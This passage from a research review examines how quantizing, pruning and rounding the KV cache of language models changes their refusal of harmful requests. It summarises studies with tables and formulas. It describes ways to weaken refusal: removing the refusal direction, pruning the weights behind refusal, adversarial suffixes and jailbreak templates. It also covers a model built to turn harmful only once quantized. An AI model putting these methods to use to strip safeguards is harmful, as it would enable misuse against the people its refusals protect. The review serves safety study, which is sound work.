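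It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger models. Kaya studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from two developers, and fully tested the mirrored and random errors in only two of the models. Nearly all the comparisons use one reply per prompt, without random sampling, whereas chat programs usually sample. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled the two replies in each pair side by side, without knowing which build had produced which. These human labels cover only the forced start, so Llama's 10.3-point drop was measured only by automatic judges. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B.

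All these studies concern accidental damage, but an attacker can also exploit rounding. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrates a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantizes it, so a safety test of the original model can't establish how harmful a quantized version could be.

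## Refusal after weights are removed

Rounding changes each weight slightly, while pruning sets the weights it selects to zero. If allowed values are 0.1 apart, rounding changes a weight by at most 0.05, but pruning a weight of 0.33 changes it by 0.33. Methods such as Wanda limit the damage on calibration text, but that text usually contains few or no harmful requests, so it gives little evidence about which weights refusal depends on.

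Suppose two weights feed the same neuron. The input to weight A is almost zero on ordinary text but large on harmful prompts, while the input to weight B is the same on both. The table gives each weight's Wanda score, which is the weight times its input.

| | Weight | Input, ordinary text | Score, ordinary text | Input, harmful prompts | Score, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 8 | 2.64 |
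| B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

On ordinary text A has the lower score, so Wanda removes it first. On a harmful prompt, this reduces the neuron's input from 2.84 to 0.20. Rounding A to 0.3 would reduce the input by only 0.24. Quantization methods that rely on calibration data, such as AWQ, can also fail to protect A, but they would then round it without special protection rather than remove it.

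A few harmful prompts in the calibration text might be enough to save A. Wanda squares the inputs before adding them up, so rare but large inputs count heavily. If a share $f$ of the calibration tokens comes from harmful prompts, A outscores B when

$$0.33\sqrt{(1-f)\cdot 0.1^2+f\cdot 8^2}>0.20$$

which holds once $f$ exceeds about 0.6%. If A's input on harmful prompts were 2 instead of 8, the share would have to reach 9%.

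Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the argument directly. They pruned two Llama chat models to 50% sparsity with Wanda, using two sets of calibration data. One set contained general instructions without safety-related prompts, and the other contained harmful AdvBench requests with Llama-2's refusals. They then tried 100 other AdvBench requests, both plain and with an adversarial suffix, a string found by automated search that makes a model more likely to comply. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

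| Model | Version | Plain requests | With adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 16 | 9 |
| | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 17 | 13 |
| | Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 17 | 24 |
| | Magnitude pruning | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1 | 1 |
| | Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 1 | 4 |
| | Wanda, calibrated on general instructions | 4 | 13 |

The success rate of suffix attacks rose by 15 points in Llama-2 and 12 in Llama-3 when the calibration data were general instructions, but by only 4 and 3 when they were refusals. This supports the calibration argument, although the test favoured it, because the calibration and test requests came from the same benchmark. The samples are also small, and Chhabra and Khalili detected refusals by searching for phrases.

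But poor calibration data can't be the whole explanation, because magnitude pruning uses no calibration data and did the most damage. It also reduced Llama-3's general ability so much that Chhabra and Khalili excluded the magnitude-pruned Llama-3 from their results.

### Light pruning by magnitude

Much lighter pruning has a less certain effect. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues examined models meant for phones, vehicles and other devices outside data centres. They took six chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ranked all the weights outside each model's output layer together by size, and removed the smallest 10% or 20%. Each version answered 100 harmful prompts from a public collection in at most 64 tokens, always taking the most probable token. The researchers identified refusals with a list of nine keywords.

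In Llama-3.2-1B, 9 of the 100 prompts changed from refusal to compliance at 10% sparsity and 14 at 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the counts were 1 and 4. Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal, most of all in small models.

These figures count only flips from refusal to compliance. Li and colleagues also report the total number of flips, and subtracting these figures from it gives the flips from compliance to refusal. Each cell below lists flips to compliance first, then flips to refusal. The last column gives their 4-bit builds for comparison.

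| Model | 10% sparsity | 20% sparsity | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 / 11 | 14 / 10 | 5 / 16 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 9 / 9 | 10 / 12 | 10 / 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 / 7 | 7 / 5 | 9 / 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 / 3 | 4 / 7 | 2 / 4 |
| All six | 28 / 35 | 44 / 40 | 34 / 46 |

At 10% sparsity, Llama-3.2-1B refused two more prompts than the original did. The most uneven shift towards compliance was in Qwen2.5-7B at 20% sparsity, where seven prompts changed from refusal to compliance and two changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time. In total, 28 prompts changed to compliance and 35 to refusal at 10% sparsity, compared with 44 and 40 at 20%, which may be the beginning of a real loss of refusals. But the study mainly shows that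 light pruning makes individual refusals unstable, especially in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini.

The keyword list also adds some noise. It includes "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful", so a reply that complies but adds a warning counts as a refusal. It may also miss refusals that contain a curly apostrophe. Abbas and colleagues had this problem, as did Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) with Llama-3.2 in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*.

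Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on small weights, which magnitude pruning removes first. They did not check which weights refusal depends on, and the net changes in refusal are too small to need this explanation.

### Deleting whole blocks

Models refuse unsafe requests less often after developers delete entire blocks. Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters, choosing the blocks whose output differed least from their input. The models refused 66 to 97% of 100 unsafe XSTest prompts before pruning and 29 to 51% afterwards. The refusal detector agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 240 replies, so measurement error is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

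In this experiment, a sixth of the calibration examples used to rank the blocks came from a set of harmful and harmless prompts, with answers from the unpruned model. Good calibration data may help little when the method must keep or delete whole blocks, because even the least important block contains some weights that the model uses to refuse.

The fall in refusals may overstate the rise in useful help for wrongdoers. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their original scores on mathematics and on calling software functions. Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the replies that weren't refusals were harmful, and many may have been too poor to help anyone.

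Whether a short retraining run after pruning restored refusal depended on the training data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples restored refusal of both kinds of prompt, and the model again refused more than half of the harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

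Removing larger parts can also weaken refusal in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel sub-networks (experts) and use only a few for each token. *SafeStart* (2026) addresses the loss of safety from running fewer experts per token to save time. It cites work by Szentmiklossy and colleagues (2026) in which permanently compressing such models also made them less safe.

### Pruning that makes models refuse more

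Pruning can also make a model refuse more harmful requests. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) used Wanda to prune only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, in three 7-billion-parameter chat models. They tested the models on 2,250 prompts, made by putting 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates. Llama-2, the safest of the three before pruning, improved the most. It refused more prompts as sparsity rose to 20%, by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm, but at 30% it refused fewer than the original. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all.

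Damage to the models' general ability does not explain the gain in refusals. Hasan and colleagues counted incomplete or irrelevant answers as successful jailbreaks, so garbled replies were not scored as refusals. Removing 20% of Llama-2's weights lowered its MMLU score only from 48.3% to 47.5%.

Hasan and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to pruned models focusing more on the harmful request and less on the story around it. They measured how much of the attention from words in the harmful task went to other words in the same task, rather than to the surrounding jailbreak. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as did refusals. But the pruned model may simply have become warier of jailbreak-style prompts, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did. The benchmarks included no harmless requests in jailbreak style, so the results can't show whether the model became warier or better at recognising harm.

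The paper's additional tests give weaker support. When AdvBench requests were placed in the same templates, the original Llama-2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the best pruned version refused 5,706. An automated suffix attack, tried on ten requests per version, succeeded four times against the original, zero times at 30% sparsity and four times at 40%. Ten requests per version are too few to explain this erratic pattern.

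Later experiments on ordinary pruning have not clearly reproduced the gain, but they differ from the original in important ways. Chhabra and Khalili pruned the same Llama-2 model much more heavily and found no benefit with general calibration data. Li and colleagues tested plain requests rather than jailbreaks. At 10% sparsity, they found slightly more flips towards refusal than away from it, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The effect may therefore be real but limited to light pruning of attention layers in well-trained models.

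Much larger gains come from choosing weights for their link to harmful output. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, first collected safe and unsafe replies from the model they wanted to prune. They calculated Wanda scores on each set, using only the tokens of the replies and not the prompts, and then ranked weights by the ratio

$$I=\frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}$$

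where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A weight that scores 0.6 on unsafe replies and 0.2 on safe ones has a ratio of about 3, so it is a better candidate for removal than a weight that scores 0.6 on both.

The study compared three ways of removing about 3% of the model's parameters. One-Pass removes the same share of weights everywhere at once. Greedy finds the component with the highest score, removes 10% of its weights, and repeats this until it reaches the target. Beam works in the same steps but keeps several candidate models at each stage, favouring those that still assign high probability to safe replies and low probability to unsafe ones. The results for Mistral-7B were as follows.

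| Version | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused | Utility (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| One-Pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy | 1.7% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Utility is another model's rating of answers to general questions. One-Pass left the model with little utility, while Greedy and Beam removed a similar number of weights and preserved most of it. Beam also reduced the success rates of four automated jailbreak attacks from 46–54% to 1–22%.

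The cost in over-refusal is high, but the model did more than become warier of everything. Si and colleagues report that refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2% with Beam, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 22.7% to 46.0%. The measure of judgement from signal detection theory therefore improves:

$$d'_{\text{original}}=z(0.557)-z(0.227)=0.89,\qquad d'_{\text{Beam}}=z(0.932)-z(0.460)=1.59$$

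The pruned model refuses more readily, and it also better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. After fine-tuning had damaged Llama-3-8B's safety training, Beam reduced unsafe replies from 20.2% to 3.7% and over-refusal from 43.0% to 24.3%. In Gemma-7B, however, over-refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0%.

Llama Guard both labelled the replies that guided the pruning and graded the final results, which is one reason for caution. Its verdicts matched GPT-5 mini's 84% of the time. The fall from 22.8% to 1.2% is too large to dismiss for this reason, but some of it may reflect Llama Guard's particular criteria for harm. The method is also not much use for compression, since removing 3% of a model's weights saves little memory.

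### Where refusal is stored

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* that the weights important for refusal make up about 3% of the total in Llama-2's chat models and are partly separable from those important for general ability. Later work has tried to locate these weights in the network.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without this training. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only prompts on which the two models in a pair disagreed. In their larger test, which used one pair, copying all the MLP layers, which process each token separately, made the model without safety training refuse 61 of 100 harmful requests. Copying the attention layers made it refuse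 only 8. Part of this difference may be due to size, since the MLP layers in these models hold several times as many weights as the attention layers.

Zong and colleagues added groups of four MLP layers one at a time, always choosing the most useful group next. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, but on their own they produced only 13 refusals out of 100. Six groups together produced 64, and adding the seventh and last reduced the number to 61. The contribution of one group depends on which others are present, so a pruning method can't reliably predict the loss of refusal by adding up the importance of the parts it removes.

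The model with all the copied MLP layers also over-refused, rejecting 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the model with the copied attention layers. If refusal depends mainly on the MLP layers, that might help explain why Hasan and colleagues got their best results by pruning only attention, although the two studies used different models and nobody has tested the connection.

Producing a harmful answer seems to depend partly on weights other than those involved in refusal. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much removing each weight would reduce the probability of a harmful reply. They then removed the weights with the largest effect, except those that mattered for harmless tasks. The removed weights made up only 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights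 in an 8-billion-parameter model. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful answers under strong jailbreaks, with limited losses on general tests, but they also refused more harmless requests.

When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal in the pruned models, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the drop in harmful answers didn't come only from additional refusals. Training on harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to produce harmful answers, which suggests the pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Pruning the weights behind refusal instead made the models less likely to decline and left them able to produce harmful answers.

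### Why the selection rule matters more than sparsity

A pruned model's sparsity is a poor guide to its safety unless we also know how the removed weights were selected. Si and colleagues removed about 3% of the parameters and brought unsafe replies close to zero. Wei and colleagues removed a similar share of Llama-2's parameters, selected for their importance to refusal, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0 to over 90%. In both cases, the models kept most of their general ability. Orgad and colleagues reduced harmful answers by removing selected weights. Removing random weights of the same size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not reproduce the drop.

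These experiments choose weights for their effect on safety, whereas compression methods choose them to save memory with little loss of general quality. Yet the rule for choosing weights also matters at the sparsities that developers use for compression. The difference between Chhabra and Khalili's builds calibrated on refusals and those calibrated on general instructions arose at the same 50% sparsity. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that, at a pruning ratio of 30%, refusal rates were up to 50% higher when the method protected structures linked to safety than when it did not.

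Ordinary pruning has still done more damage to refusal at high sparsity than at low. The mixed and positive results come from models that lost 30% of their weights or less, while magnitude pruning to 50% and the deletion of whole blocks both caused large losses of refusal. This is consistent with the idea that a pruning rule that ignores refusal can spare the weights it depends on by chance when removing few weights, but not when removing half. The sparsity at which losses begin may also depend on how widely training has spread refusal through the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026, *Addition by Subtraction*) gradually removed neurons important for safety during fine-tuning and trained the rest of the model to take over their function. The resulting models were much harder to make unsafe by pruning.

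## How compression alters the internal signal behind refusal

Refusal rates only show that compression has changed a model's behaviour. Most attempts to find out what has changed inside the model measure the refusal direction.

### The refusal direction

While a model reads a prompt, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation, and every layer adds something to that list. In Llama-2-7B each list has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that refusal in chat models depends on one direction in this space. To compute it, they take the average activation over a set of harmful requests and subtract the average over a set of harmless ones:

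$$\mathbf r=\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

If $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation $\mathbf x$ means computing

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-(\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\mathbf x)\,\hat{\mathbf r}$$

In a simplified example, activations have only two numbers and average (4, 3) for harmful requests and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $\hat{\mathbf r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along this direction, which is called its projection. Removing the direction from this activation leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection is zero. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives the harmful average.

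Arditi and colleagues tested chat models on 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which the models normally refused. When they removed the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. These two results show that the direction is a cause of refusal.

Describing refusal with a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that they differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the directions for refusing vague requests or tasks the model can't perform. Yet pushing activations along any of these directions has much the same effect, increasing refusal at the expense of more over-refusal. One direction is therefore enough to control refusal,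 but compression could damage one kind of refusal while the average direction hardly changes.

### How far quantization and pruning move the direction

Chhabra and Khalili recomputed the direction in compressed copies of two Llama chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They calculated a candidate at every layer and at several tokens near the end of the prompt, then used 32 further requests of each kind to choose the candidate that worked best when removed and added. The table shows the cosine between each copy's direction and the original model's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The last column repeats the success rates of their suffix attacks.

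| Model | Build | Cosine | Same layer and token as original? | Suffix attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8-bit | 0.996 | yes | not tested |
| | AWQ | 0.996 | yes | not tested |
| | Wanda, general instructions | 0.539 | no | 24% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | no | 13% |
| | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | no | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8-bit | 0.990 | yes | not tested |
| | AWQ | 0.994 | yes | not tested |
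| | Wanda, general instructions | 0.902 | yes | 13% |
| | Wanda, refusals | 0.732 | no | 4% |

Quantization rotated the refusal direction by 5 to 8 degrees, and pruning rotated it by 26 to 70 degrees. The direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model, since removing it disabled refusal and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because pruning moves the direction.

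Their own figures give this explanation little support. They didn't test the quantized builds against attacks, and relied on earlier work for the claim that those builds are safer. The cosine results for the pruned builds contradict the explanation. In both models, calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on general instructions did, but produced a build that resisted attacks better.

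Some of the apparent change in direction also comes from measuring in different places. In four of the five pruned builds, the best candidate direction came from a different layer or token than in the original model, and directions from two different places would differ somewhat even in an unchanged model. The fifth build, measured in the same place as the original, has a cosine of 0.902. Even a cosine of 0.337 is far higher than chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

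The difference between quantization and pruning may also reflect how much damage each did overall. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared the two methods at similar perplexity in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Duan used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features, to check which features still responded to the same tokens after compression. Rounding to 6 bits and pruning 16 to 18% of the weights damaged largely the same features, with an overlap of 79 to 86%. Chhabra and Khalili removed half the weights, so their pruned models may have suffered more damage of every kind.

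Small changes in the cosine are hard to interpret without knowing how precisely the refusal direction can be measured. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) proposes estimating the direction twice within each model, from separate halves of the prompts. If the two estimates have a cosine of 0.99 in both the original and the compressed model, but the cosine between the models is 0.95, the direction has probably turned. If the compressed model's own two estimates agree only at 0.95, its estimates may just be noisier. Using this test, the paper finds that the direction turned at 4 bits but detects no movement at 8 bits.

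### Refusal can change while the direction stays the same

Even a perfectly stable direction does not guarantee stable refusal. Suppose that rounding adds the same vector $\boldsymbol\delta$ to the activation for every prompt. The new direction is

$$(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmful}}+\boldsymbol\delta)-(\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{harmless}}+\boldsymbol\delta)=\mathbf r$$

so the cosine is exactly 1. But every projection has moved by $\hat{\mathbf r}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$. In the two-number example, the average harmful request has a projection of 4.8 and the average harmless one −0.2. If the model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 4, a shift of −1 takes the harmful average down to 3.8 and turns a typical refusal into compliance. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is as wide as before. This is the internal equivalent of a model becoming less wary without becoming worse at recognising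 harm.

The projection should therefore be more informative than the cosine. Kaya measured it at the start of the reply in the builds with real and artificial rounding errors, and the main results went in the expected direction. The projection fell in the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, which had become more compliant after a forced start, and rose in the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, which had become more cautious. Reversing the rounding error moved the projection in the opposite direction in both models.

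The projection did not reliably predict which builds would behave differently. Kaya found a rank correlation between the change in projection and the change in compliance of −0.44 across 15 builds of Qwen (p = 0.10) and −0.54 across 14 builds of Llama (p = 0.047), where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The Llama build with twice the real error refused more than any other, yet its projection fell. In Qwen, 4-bit rounding lowered the projection even further when the model began its own reply, but the model's compliance with jailbreaks did not clearly change. Rounding evidently shifts the refusal signal, but other changes must also affect what the model does.

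Another way to examine this signal is to check which words a model is close to producing before it starts its reply. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) did this for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. They counted words about danger, illegality and refusal among the 100 most likely at each layer. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request produces more such words than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means the model doesn't separate the two kinds of request.

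At 8 bits, the score changed by no more than 0.011 in any of the six models tested. At 4 bits, it fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B and hardly changed in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In all three, words associated with complying became relatively more common on harmful requests. But the share of harmful replies fell slightly in Qwen3-1.7B (from 20.4% to 18.8%) and Qwen3-8B, and stayed at 4.8% in Qwen3-4B. These internal changes may reveal a weakness that a stronger attack could exploit, but on the requests tested they predicted behaviour no better than Kaya's projections did.

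### Rounding the KV cache

The most extensive attempt to link refusal to the model's internals concerns the KV cache, not the weights. The cache holds two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token at every layer. To generate the next token, the model compares the current token with the keys to set how much each earlier token counts, then combines the values in those proportions. Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values. They tested eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks and used WildGuard to classify the replies.

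No number of bits was safe for every model. Qwen2.5-7B began to fail at 6 bits, where it lost 5 of its 18 refusals in a small test. Gemma-2-9B lost less than 1% of its AdvBench refusals at 3 bits but 92% at 2 bits. The table shows refusal rates on AdvBench for nine of the models, with perplexity as a multiple of the original model's in brackets.

| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
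| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 93.5% (1.19) | 55.8% (4.9) | 1.9% (146) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 10.0% (6,900) | 19.4% (10,700) | 20.2% (8,110) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 91.9% (1.09) | 47.7% (9.1) | 14.4% (13,750) |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 61.9% (1.03) | 63.5% (1.35) | 17.7% (27) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 94.4% (1.12) | 96.3% (4.8) | 40.6% (254) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 88.5% (1.03) | 74.6% (1.26) | 16.9% (42) |
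| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 98.8% (1.02) | 98.3% (1.52) | 8.1% (335) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 98.5% (1.02) | 97.3% (1.20) | 49.2% (9.9) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8% | 99.0% (1.10) | 98.1% (3.6) | 1.5% (2,680) |

Xu and colleagues' main result is that Mistral-7B, when quantized to 4 bits, complies with 15.2% of the requests it originally refused, while its perplexity rises by only 3%. They call this a silent failure because a developer who checks only perplexity would miss it. But the 15.2% counts only changes from refusal to compliance. The original model refused 328 of the 520 requests, and the 4-bit model complied with 50 of those. It still refused 322 requests in total, so it must have refused 44 that the original had complied with. The changes in the two directions nearly cancel out, so they are no evidence of a net loss of refusals.

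Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of a silent loss. At 4 bits, with the same small rise in perplexity, it complied with 26 requests it had originally refused and refused at most 8 it had originally complied with. At 3 bits, its refusal rate was 17 points lower than the original, while its perplexity was only 26% higher. Most of the other large losses in the table came with an obvious breakdown. At 6 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity was already 277 times the original, and its score on a test of following instructions had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, kept its refusals at 3 bits even though its perplexity rose almost fivefold.

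A standard 8-bit setting can also reduce refusals. With vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals when the cache used one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% when it used another. The model lost only 0.2% under simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced values.

Rounding the attention keys causes most of the loss of refusals. When Xu and colleagues rounded only Qwen2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits, 475 of its 515 refusals changed to compliance, compared with 3 when they rounded only the values. Keys help determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token, so the rounding mainly disrupts that weighting. When they rounded both, 465 refusals changed to compliance, and every changed reply differed from the original at its first token. In Mistral-7B, only 4 of the 50 changed replies differed at the first token, and the rest diverged within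 the next thirty. The idea that refusal depends on the first word or two of a reply fits Qwen2.5-7B much better than Mistral-7B.

### Why refusal might be more sensitive than perplexity

Xu and colleagues explain silent failures by comparing the strength of the refusal signal with the rounding noise. Let an activation $\mathbf h$ have $d$ dimensions, and suppose that rounding adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each of them. Squared size is called energy, so the signal-to-noise ratio over the whole activation is

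$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf h\rVert^2}{d\,\sigma^2}$$

If refusal depends on only $r$ of those dimensions, and $\mathbf h_S$ is the part of the activation that lies in them, the ratio for refusal is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf h_S\rVert^2}{r\,\sigma^2}$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{refusal}}}{\mathrm{SNR}_{\text{all}}}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf h_S\rVert^2/r}{\lVert\mathbf h\rVert^2/d}=\alpha$$

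where $\alpha$ is the average energy of a refusal dimension relative to that of an average dimension. Suppose the overall ratio is 1,000 and refusal dimensions carry a hundredth of the average energy. Their ratio is then 10. In terms of size instead of energy, the noise is about 3% of the signal overall but 32% of the refusal signal. Perplexity depends on the whole activation, so it could stay nearly constant while refusal became unreliable.

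The argument depends on the refusal signal being weak, not on it occupying few dimensions. If those dimensions carried average energy, $\alpha$ would be 1 and refusal would be as robust as everything else. Xu and colleagues assume the signal is weak instead of measuring it. They chose values of $\alpha$ between 0.001 and 0.01 because those would account for the gap they saw between perplexity and refusal.

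Duan's results support part of the argument, that rounding damages weak signals first. In Gemma-2-2B at 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6% even though 19% of the features had degraded, so it was a poor measure of this damage. But Duan looked at features in general, so the results don't show whether those behind refusal are weak.

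One of Xu and colleagues' own experiments doesn't easily fit the idea. When they rounded only the weaker half of the channels (the individual numbers in each key and value) in Qwen2.5-7B's first layer to 3 bits, none of the model's 515 refusals flipped, whereas rounding a random half flipped 254. But if the weaker channels had their own, finer rounding scale, that may have protected them.

Noise alone can't explain the largest losses either. Xu and colleagues also model refusal as a threshold: the model refuses when a score exceeds the threshold by some margin $m$, and rounding adds random noise with standard deviation $s$ to the score. The probability that a refusal flips is then

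$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 4 standard deviations at 4 bits, almost no refusals flip. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the steps five times as large, so the margin shrinks to 0.8 standard deviations and about 21% flip. This helps to explain why failure can begin so suddenly.

But in this model, no amount of random noise can bring the probability of losing a refusal to 50%, because the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. Gemma-2-9B lost 92% of its refusals at 2 bits and Qwen2.5-72B lost 98%. Losses that large require an error that consistently pushes towards compliance, or a language model that no longer works properly.

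### Outlier channels

A few channels in the keys and values have a much wider range than the rest. When all the channels share one rounding scale, these outliers make the rounding coarser for the others, just as a single large weight does for its group. At 4 bits there are 16 allowed values with 15 steps between them, so an outlier channel with a range of 30 makes each step 2. A channel with a range of only 1.5 then loses most of its variation. It would have steps of 0.1 if it had its own scale.

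Xu and colleagues use this to diagnose why a model loses refusals. They find the layer where rounding flips the most refusals, and round it once with a shared scale and once with a separate scale for each channel. Their diagnostic, per-channel reduction, is the share of the flips that separate scales prevent:

$$\mathrm{PCR}=1-\frac{\text{flips with separate scales}}{\text{flips with a shared scale}}$$

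They use it, together with the number of sensitive layers, to distinguish three ways of failing:

- Outliers crush the refusal signal. Refusal depends on ordinary channels that the shared scale rounds too coarsely, so separate scales restore it and PCR is high.
- Refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. These already have steps that are small relative to their range, so separate scales help little and PCR is low.
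- The damage is spread over many layers, and repairing any one of them is not enough.

Gemma-2-9B is the clearest case of crushing by outliers. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced its lost refusals at 2 bits from 92% to 3%. Perplexity had risen 335-fold without this change, so the finer scales probably restored the model as a whole and not refusal in particular. In Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits, the same change reduced lost refusals only from 90.3% to 88.2%. Keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits reduced them to 1.9%, which shows that much of the damage starts in those layers.

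The evidence for the categories is weaker than the evidence for these repairs. No model had a PCR below 30%, the range Xu and colleagues set for refusal carried by outliers. Qwen2.5-7B's PCR of 54.5% on their small set of prompts puts it in the middle category, but its 74.2% on AdvBench puts it among the models that finer scales should fix, and they do not fix it. Yi-1.5-9B seemed to have sensitive layers throughout the network, since rounding any one of 33 of its 48 layers flipped more than 10% of refusals in the small set. On AdvBench, rounding a single layer never flipped more than 5.9%.

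*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, treats the single-direction and many-direction accounts of refusal as two ends of a spectrum. They argue that a model's place on it depends on how developers trained it to refuse, not on its architecture. The two Qwen2.5 models fit this only loosely. At 3 bits, the most sensitive layer was the first in the 7-billion-parameter model and the fifth in the 72-billion-parameter model, and only the smaller model collapsed at 4 bits.

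### What the 2-bit results can show

A model whose cache is quantized to 2 bits can seem to become both too cautious and too compliant. Yi-1.5-9B originally refused 2.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but it refused 85.2% with a 2-bit cache. It also complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had originally refused. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

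The figures suggest a more general failure. Yi had refused 153 of the 200 unsafe prompts and still refused 69 of those at 2 bits. Even if it also refused all 47 unsafe prompts it had previously answered, its refusal rate on unsafe prompts would be only 58%, well below the 85% on harmless ones. A model that could no longer judge harm should refuse both kinds about equally often. Yi's perplexity was 42 times the original, so many of its replies were probably garbled, and the classifier still had to label them.

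Xu and colleagues found that WildGuard had counted broken text from Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits as refusal. On 16 prompts, rounding only the keys made the model comply, but rounding the values as well seemed to restore its refusals. These supposed refusals were much less coherent than the compliant replies and averaged 76 characters, compared with 1,137.

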